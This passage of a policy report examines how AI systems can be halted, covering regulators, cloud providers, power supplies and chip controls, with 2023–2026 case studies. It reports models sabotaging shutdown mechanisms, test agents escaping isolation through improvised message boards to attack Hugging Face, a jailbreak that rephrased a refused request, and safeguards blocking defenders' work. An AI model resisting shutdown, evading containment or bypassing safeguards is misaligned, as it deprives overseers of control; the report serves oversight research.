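COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is his example of missing authority. American courts used it for years despite documented problems with its accuracy and racial bias. A court could easily have stopped consulting the scores, but no institution had the job of reviewing the program and suspending it.

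The result reverses for physical harm, where technology was missing in 51 of 64 cases, and for what Perez calls agentic systems, where it was missing in 30 of 35. He counts a system as agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little human supervision. Of those 30 systems, 15 were vehicles and eight were robots. Many of the vehicle and robot cases probably resemble the 2016 crash in which a Tesla drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from a bright sky. Only six of the systems were software agents, so the data provide little evidence about the AI agents that companies now sell.

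Of the agentic systems, 32 percent were stopped, compared with 18 percent of the non-agentic ones. Perez can't tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or those machines are more dangerous. Permits may partly explain the difference, since a regulator can suspend a driverless car company's permit, but nobody needs a permit to make a deepfake.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is less certain than the number of stops. The two language models that classified the incidents agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez also decided in advance to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although he accepts that reliably screening such content beforehand is not technically feasible. Giving that limitation more weight would move many cases into the technical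 category. The database also does not include halts that worked so well that nobody reported an incident.

### Cruise: a permit the state could suspend

California's action against the driverless taxi company Cruise is the closest AI has come to an aviation grounding. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service.

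A company may not run driverless cars on California's public roads without a DMV permit, and the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety. It used this power against Cruise, which it also accused of misrepresenting safety information. Officials did not have to go to court first. They also did not have to find the cars, since Cruise ran the whole fleet and could call it in. The DMV had already suspended a smaller company, Pony.ai, in 2021.

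The suspension applied only to Cruise, so it was more like suspending an airline's operating certificate than grounding an aircraft type. Cruise's rival Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco. The DMV also had no authority outside California. Cruise voluntarily paused its driverless cars elsewhere two days later, and it had not resumed its driverless taxi service when its owner, General Motors, stopped funding it in December 2024.

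Federal officials took a milder approach to Tesla in December 2023. They had the company recall about two million cars over a driver-assistance feature, but the recall was a software update, and Perez notes that every car stayed on the road. When a manufacturer can update its whole fleet remotely, a regulator can require changes to a system instead of halting it.

### Italy: privacy law applied to a chatbot

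In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to act against OpenAI. The company didn't need a permit to offer ChatGPT, so the Garante had no permit to suspend. The regulation, adopted six years before ChatGPT's release, lets a national authority temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data.

On 30 March the Garante provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, appeared to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no office in the EU, but it faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. OpenAI disagreed but blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

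The block lasted about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

The Garante had stopped a service in one country, but the model behind it kept running elsewhere. People in Italy could get around the block with software that disguised their location. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also used OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy. OpenAI could comply without closing ChatGPT worldwide because a user's internet address usually shows which country they are in. The American case three years later involved users' nationality, which an internet address does not reveal.

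### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers screened requests to it and passed risky ones to a weaker model.

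That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's top investors, were stress-testing Fable 5, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026). They found a jailbreak, a way around some of its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next 24 hours, largely from unnamed sources. Amazon shared its findings with the administration on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies also called officials.

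On Friday morning officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The law firm HSF Kramer says the 90 minutes was the deadline for obeying the Commerce Department's order, but according to Axios, the order had not arrived yet.

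The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Americans could legally keep using both, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it blocked everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. that evening.

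The government probably intended this. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, by phone that evening that the order meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out. Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to the report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

Chubu Electric closed its Hamaoka reactors at the Japanese prime minister's request, without being ordered to. Anthropic refused a request and then obeyed an order within hours, so the claim of legal force made a clear difference in its case. That claim didn't have to be legally sound, as long as the company was unwilling to challenge it.

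The government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access to Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

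### Two accounts of the danger

The administration described the order as a last resort. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed to make a working "cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both this account and the company's. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026: *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

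Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow jailbreak, which turned up a few minor, known flaws. It said it had told the government about the release in advance and had spent weeks testing the safeguards with officials. Later it ran the same tests on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model tested, including Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most worrying result, a demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws.

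Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, largely agreed with Anthropic. In her account, quoted by thezvi, the researchers gave Fable code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues. Fable refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it did, and after several manual steps they had scripts that tested the repairs. Programmers ask for such repairs every day. But Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and the government never published its own evidence.

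The two sides may also have been answering different questions. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two reasons to control a model: that it adds to what an adversary can already do, or that it has any dangerous capability. Anthropic's tests address the first reason. On the second view, it matters little that the demonstration was harmless, since a bypass that works once might later expose something worse, and nobody can take a capability back after it has spread.

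The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on this jailbreak, since nobody has shown that it unlocked capabilities that weaker models lack. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

The FAA also grounded the 737 MAX on tentative evidence, but it published its reasons with the order. The letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic said that by that evening the government had offered only verbal evidence about a possible narrow jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order followed the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

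### Is using a model remotely an export?

The government did not publicly state the order's legal basis. The provisions Commerce relied on are known because Bloomberg obtained the letter and, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published it on 16 June.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company. Commerce normally controls exports through published rules, which take time to write and give everyone affected advance notice. An "is informed" letter is private and needs no public consultation. Kessler told Congress that the bureau does not necessarily consult the State, Defense and Energy departments about these letters either, although those departments review ordinary licence applications.

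Commerce has fairly regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions in the letter:

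- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision fits badly, because a British accountant using Fable, for example, is not a military-intelligence user in one of those countries. The larger problem is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything.

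The law treats some transfers inside the United States as exports. An American company that shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California makes a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. The rule applies most naturally to model weights, as Rozenshtein points out, so it could have covered Anthropic's foreign employees who worked with them. But ordinary users receive only answers, not the weights.

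Commerce's record supports the view that this is not an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department issued opinions that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Under a 2016 rule, merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls don't cover it.

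Commerce could reply that remote access may eventually give away much of what the weights contain, because a competitor can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But the Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled software, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

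Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, which is that some of a model's answers might count as technology, such as instructions for carrying out a cyberattack. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. This would justify controlling those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block them, which was the disputed point. The letter also named the models themselves and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build.

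Commerce therefore seems to have a plausible case for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling ordinary use. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June after its employees in Canada lost access, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on either question.

Anthropic did not sue. It was not simply afraid of litigation, because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate attempt to label it a supply-chain risk. A judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" that August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But wilfully breaking US export law can lead to up to 20 years in prison, and the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal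 Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Negotiating got its models back in under three weeks, faster than many lawsuits.

### The three halts and the six conditions

| Condition | Cruise, 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable permission | Yes, state permits | None | None, so Commerce imposed a licence requirement |
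| Legal category | Driverless cars under Cruise's permits | OpenAI's use of data from people in Italy | Two models, by name |
| Few and known operators | One company | One company | One company |
| Shared service | Cruise's control of its own fleet | OpenAI's servers | Servers run by Anthropic and its cloud partners |
| Power to act at once | Yes | Yes | Claimed, but untested in court |
| Territory | California only | Italy only | In effect, worldwide |

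Anthropic had no licence that the Commerce Department could suspend, so in June 2026 the department began requiring one. Anthropic had been free to offer its models to almost anyone, but from 5:21 p.m. it needed a licence to offer them in most of the world. This was as fast as suspending a certificate, but it depends on a disputed reading of export law. If a court rejected that reading, the government would lose this substitute for suspension.

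The order had a greater effect abroad than the FAA's grounding of the DC-10. In 1979 Britain could let its airlines fly the DC-10 again because they had the planes and Britain issued the certificates. In 2026 Britain had no copy of the AI system that it could switch back on. The British prime minister asked the United States to exempt British users, and it refused, according to reports that thezvi quotes.

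A similar order might not cut off everyone next time. Everyone lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' nationality. If Anthropic becomes able to check nationality reliably, it could comply with the same order by cutting off only foreigners, and the government would need another legal basis to stop the model completely.

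Fable 5 was also easy to withdraw. It had been public for three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Halting a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would meet much more resistance, from customers as well as the developer.

### What the order could not reach

Anthropic could withdraw its models within hours because only it and its cloud partners were running them. If someone had stolen the weights, or Anthropic had published them, closing its service would not have stopped those copies. The letter also had no effect on Kimi K2.7, which could reproduce the same exploit. That model came from a Chinese company, which had no reason to obey an American licence requirement.

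The order also did not cover other American developers. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. But officials published no test for whether a model reaches it. To cover other developers, Commerce would have to send each one its own letter or write a general rule, which would need a technical definition of the models it covers.

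The threat of another letter may have some of the same effect. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI agreed to release its next model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". In October, a senior Pentagon official was still recommending export controls as a way to discipline AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). But a threat works only on companies that want to stay on good terms with the government, and OpenAI was delaying a release, which is easier than withdrawing a model people already use.

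A developer's internal use is harder to halt. Anthropic's American employees could legally keep running both models throughout, and the letter did not ban the company from training new ones. Export controls regulate who receives something, so they are a poor tool for stopping a company from using its own model in its own data centre.

An accident the following month showed why a government might want to halt an AI system. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced, using about 1,200 AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Perez. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion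 to its own agents, and until then no official could have known which company to order to stop.

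## Who could switch off an AI model that is already running?

The halt of June 2026 depended on Anthropic's willingness to obey. If a developer refused, or did not know what its own system was doing, someone else would have to stop the system, perhaps the company renting out the servers or even the one supplying the electricity.

Who can stop an AI system also depends on which part of it has to stop. Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The model, which runs on its developer's servers, reads an invoice and produces an instruction to pay £4,000, but it cannot make the payment. A separate program, which the furniture maker runs on a rented server, holds the password to the company's bank account and passes the instruction to the bank. Whoever controls that program can stop it like any other software, for example by cancelling the password.

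Perez identifies six sites where someone could halt such a system, and a halt at any one of them is partial:

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | New output | Instructions the agent program has already received |
| Links to tools and services | The company using the agent | Access to that tool, such as a bank account | The program, which may retry or find another route |
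| The server running the agent program | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider | That copy of the program | The model, for all its other users; the program can also start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The developer, often on rented machines | Answers to every user's requests | The agent program and any actions already under way |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Access to processors | Chips that owners already have, since export controls govern buying and not use |
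| The power supply | The electricity company or the data centre | Equipment at that site | Copies elsewhere |

If the developer stopped its model, the furniture maker's program might still send the payments it had queued. The furniture maker could stop its own program, but the model would keep running for other users. Neither step would recover money already sent to the wrong supplier. Cutting the power might make things worse, because it can destroy the logs of what the agent did.

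### The developer

The developer of a hosted model is in the best position to stop it, because the developer controls both the model and the servers running it, even if those servers are rented. The developer can remotely block one customer, one country or everyone.

Telling the model to stop is less reliable. Perez describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with more than 100,000 trials across 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. When the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which takes priority over the user's messages, most models became more likely to resist.

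The scenarios were artificial, and in a benchmark of more realistic ones, the rate of misbehaviour aimed at avoiding shutdown was only about 16 percent. Agents can also be too obedient. One shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. Shutting down an agent reliably therefore requires controls that it can't alter and a way to check who is giving the order.

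The leading developers have made no clear commitment to halt a running model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a safety framework, but Perez found that these deal with delaying development or release. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

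### What OpenAI noticed, and when

A developer also has to notice that something needs stopping. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

- **26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
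- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents in a test of hacking ability, but the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** Heavy use by the agents had crashed the internal software service they were using to communicate. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests two days later.
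- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- **11–13 July:** Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **19 July:** OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected that activity to the break-in at Hugging Face and began to contain it.

OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the decision to let it run. On 5 July, OpenAI imposed a partial halt. It closed one channel but kept running the tests, and within days the agents had found another. Perez acknowledges that his six sites leave out the channel through which a group of agents communicates.

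Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems by closing the route the agents had used, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the exposed credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This took two days from detection, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But Hugging Face had no control over the agents, and OpenAI did not begin containing them for another week. OpenAI (2026) later found that the agents had also used other people's accounts on four other services. It said it had found no other break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face.

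When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI asked the company whether OpenAI was affected, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help in cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI discovered, almost by accident, that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI then deactivated the research model that had done most of the damage.

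Until then, officials could not have known whom to order to stop, because even Hugging Face couldn't tell which model was attacking it. Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model.

A government could have halted a whole category of activity, as the FAA did when it grounded every MD-11 before anyone knew why one had lost an engine. An order to every AI developer to suspend hacking tests would have stopped OpenAI's agents. But officials would have had to guess that a developer's test was responsible, and the order would not have stopped a criminal running an open-weight model.

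### The cloud provider

If a developer refuses to stop a model, the cloud provider can shut off the servers running it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, though its data miss some owners. By comparison, eight airlines flew the DC-10 in the United States.

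Most of these companies rent computing power to others. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) shows that both developers still rented most of their computing power in autumn 2026. Two or three companies could therefore stop most of what either developer does, including training new models and internal use by American employees, neither of which the June 2026 order prohibited.

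The cloud is not a separate chokepoint for every developer. Google DeepMind presumably relies mostly on computing power owned by its parent company, and xAI owned most of what it used even before SpaceX bought it. If Google refused to stop one of its own models, there would be no independent cloud company to ask. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly also interested in owning more of their computing power, and doing so would weaken this chokepoint further.

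A cloud provider has commercial reasons to hesitate before cutting off a leading AI developer. The developer is among its largest customers, and the businesses that use the developer's models would lose access too. But the provider can suspend one customer's account and leave the others running. That matters because organizations other than the leading developers use most AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

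### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows who is paying, which chips the customer has rented and for how long. It can also measure how much electricity the chips draw and how much data passes between them. It can often tell from these records whether a customer is training a large model or running one. It doesn't normally know which model the customer is running or what the model's users are asking, because providers promise not to look at customers' data and customers can encrypt much of it.

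A cloud provider knows more about what its machines are running when it runs the model itself. The big clouds all sell ready-made access to models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as open-weight models, according to Epoch AI. The provider has loaded these models onto its own machines, so it can identify a particular one and withdraw it. If a customer instead rents bare machines and loads an open-weight model, the provider may see only that the chips are in use.

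Microsoft ran into this limit in 2025, when the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's own monitoring had not uncovered this. The company investigated using its business records, without looking at the customer's content, and in September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere by then.

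### When providers have cut customers off

Cloud contracts give providers broad rights to stop service. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, lets the company suspend an account immediately on notice if the customer's use poses a security risk. Amazon can also end the agreement immediately to comply with the law or a government request. The largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon or Microsoft could stop serving one of them as easily.

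In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler, with little more than a day's notice, that it was suspending the site's hosting account for failing to remove violent posts. Parler sued, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. The site came back about five weeks later with another host.

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the suspension. Nayara was operating legally in India, so Microsoft was caught between two jurisdictions, as SWIFT had been over Iran.

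No cloud provider appears to have cut off a leading AI developer. Parler's return on another host suggests that a cloud is a weak chokepoint for a website. It should be a much stronger one for a frontier developer, because hardly any other company would have enough idle chips to take over its work. OpenAI, for example, could not quickly replace a tenth of the world's AI computing power. A cloud provider would have less power over someone running a single copy of a small model, who could move it elsewhere in an afternoon.

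### A plan to regulate AI through the cloud

In their 2024 paper *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed giving cloud providers four formal roles in AI regulation. Providers would protect the models on their servers from theft, keep records that governments could use, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. The last role would turn a provider's contractual right to cut off a customer into a regulatory tool. Heim and colleagues argued that much of the checking would not require reading customers' data, because providers' existing records could show how much computing a job used and whether it was training or inference.

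The United States had already started on the record-keeping. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly to make hacking easier to trace. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement that they report foreign customers who trained certain powerful models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule covering both requirements. It would also have let the Commerce Secretary prohibit or restrict cloud accounts for particular foreign customers or countries involved in malicious hacking.

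Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reporting duty. His own 2021 order stayed in force, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the rule. In October 2026, Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed gave anyone the power to halt the servers, chips or electricity behind an AI system.

The proposed rule would have filled just part of that gap, because it covered only foreign customers. It could have helped investigators trace a foreign attacker who rented American servers. But it would have given officials no way to cut off an American developer, and it would not have identified OpenAI as the source of the July attack.

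### Cutting off the electricity

Every running copy of an AI model needs electricity, so cutting the power could stop it. Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers electricity customers that draw at least 75 megawatts, which includes many new AI data centres. Those that connect to the grid after 2025 must generally have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply in an emergency.

Texas's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), decides when supply is so short that utilities have to disconnect customers, and instructs the utilities to do so. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, writes the detailed rules. None of these bodies has to judge what a data centre is computing.

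Texas passed the law to protect the grid. A winter storm in February 2021 had left millions without electricity, and legislators did not want fast-growing data centres to make the next shortage worse. The law can therefore be used only during a power shortage, so it would not cover a dangerous model running when there was electricity to spare. Officials who used it anyway would face much the same legal problem as the German ministry in 2011, which relied on a nuclear safety power without showing that any reactor was unsafe.

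The law also allows a data centre to keep computing during some emergencies. ERCOT can have certain large customers either reduce their demand or switch to their own backup generators. Switching to generators helps the grid as much as reducing demand, but it doesn't stop any chips. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Grid operators had to cut generation quickly to keep the system stable. A utility that tried to halt AI by disconnecting data centres could therefore disturb everyone else's supply while the chips kept running, at least until the generators ran out of fuel.

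The 75-megawatt threshold would also miss small operators. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 700 watts. According to Epoch AI, a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, or about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, so 75 megawatts could run about 54,000 of them. A server with eight H100s is enough to run a copy of many open-weight models. It needs only about 11 kilowatts and could sit in an ordinary office building.

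The largest AI data centres hold only a minority of the world's AI computing power. As of July 2026, more than 60 huge AI data centres were operating or under construction, with capacity equivalent to about 27 percent of the AI computing power already deployed, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Shutting them all down would leave at least 73 percent of the deployed total running, and would also cut off every other customer at those sites.

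### Halting a hosted model and a downloaded one

The difference between hosted and open-weight models is easiest to see by counting who would have to comply. Suppose a developer offers a model only through its own service, which runs on servers rented from two clouds. A government orders the model halted:

- If the developer agrees, only one company has to comply. It stops the model on both clouds, and the cloud companies don't have to do anything.
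- If the developer refuses, two companies have to comply. Both clouds must suspend the developer's account, because if only one did, the developer could keep serving some users from the other.

Officials would need to contact at most three companies, whose names they already know. The cloud providers might not know which of the developer's machines ran the banned model, so they might have to stop its other models too. The weights would remain in storage, so the developer could restart the model if it regained access to enough chips. Agent programs that used the model would keep running and might switch to a competitor's model.

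Suppose that the developer had published the weights, that 5,000 people and organisations had downloaded them, and that ten cloud companies offered the model as a service. These numbers are invented to illustrate where the difficulty lies. Officials could easily name twelve parties able to act: the developer could close its own service, the website that distributed the files could remove them to prevent new downloads there, and the ten cloud companies could each withdraw the model.

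The remaining 5,000 would each have to stop using the model and delete their copies, bringing the total to 5,012. Nobody would have a full list of them. Some would be running the model on rented machines without telling the cloud company what it was, and others on their own machines. If 99 percent obeyed, 50 copies would remain, and their owners could make more.

Hugging Face used such a copy in its response to the July attack. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own infrastructure. An order to the model's developer or to a cloud company could not have stopped that copy, and an attacker with the same files would have been just as hard to cut off.

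The largest open-weight models are somewhat easier to control, because running them well takes expensive equipment that is mostly in data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready various methods of control are. It identifies no technological obstacle to monitoring or restricting chips at the data-centre level. It gives controls on consumer hardware, such as gaming chips, its lowest rating, which is reserved for ideas without a working prototype.

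## What can control of the chip supply stop, and how fast?

Every copy of an AI model needs chips, including the downloaded copies that no developer or cloud provider can switch off. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so the supply chain is a good chokepoint for stopping new ones. Controlling it has much less effect on the installed base, meaning the chips already sold and running, because those chips need little more from their makers.

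### From lithography machines to data centres

A chip designer such as Nvidia sends its design to a fabrication plant, or fab. The fab forms the circuits with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. A packaging plant then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Server makers build the finished chips into machines for data centres.

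The chip designers' shares in the table below come from Epoch AI's *AI chip production*.

| Step | Main companies | Direct jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, the only supplier | Netherlands |
| Other chip-making equipment | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and a few others | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC, which makes nearly all the leading AI chips; Samsung and Intel are its closest rivals | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
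| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all of it | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 60 percent of AI computing power; Google and Amazon, with much of the rest | United States |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025 | United States for the companies, the host country for each site |

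A stop order to Nvidia alone would miss many chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Josh You in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. TSMC is a narrower chokepoint, because it makes chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

The United States also claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, a product made with American technology or equipment can need an American export licence. The rule can apply to advanced chips made abroad because advanced fabs depend on American equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rule. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay BIS about $36 million for shipping foreign-made sensors and software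 to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

Even so, American officials and legislators usually want allies to act too. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron but give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A worldwide halt to new chips would also need China's cooperation, since Huawei designs AI chips and another Chinese company, SMIC, makes them.

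### What a one-year cut-off would do

By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The total has grown a good deal since then. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

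Suppose that chip sales had always doubled every three quarters and that nobody had ever retired a chip. Each quarter's sales would be about 1.26 times the previous quarter's. If the current quarter's sales are 100 units, sales in the earlier quarters were about 79, 63, 50, 40 and so on. All the quarters together add up to about 485 units, so the installed base equals about 4.8 quarters of current sales.

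Now suppose that governments stop all sales for a year. Without the cut-off, the next four quarters would have added 126, 159, 200 and 252 units, bringing the total to about 1,222. With it, the total stays at 485, or about 40 percent of what it would otherwise have been. The same method gives other periods:

| Length of cut-off | Capacity compared with no cut-off |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% |
| 9 months | 50% |
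| 1 year | 40% |
| 2 years | 16% |

These percentages measure the growth that the order prevents. At the end of the year, the world still has as many working chips as it had at the start, and every model that was running on the day of the order can still run.

The example assumes constant growth, which is wrong for the early years but changes the result little. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, so sales before 2024 were smaller than the example implies. But those sales make up only about a tenth of the example's installed base, and even leaving them out entirely would lower the 40 percent only to 37. Actual growth in the installed base gives a similar answer. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it would have grown that much again, a one-year cut-off would leave 38 percent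 of the capacity there would otherwise have been.

Other omissions matter more:

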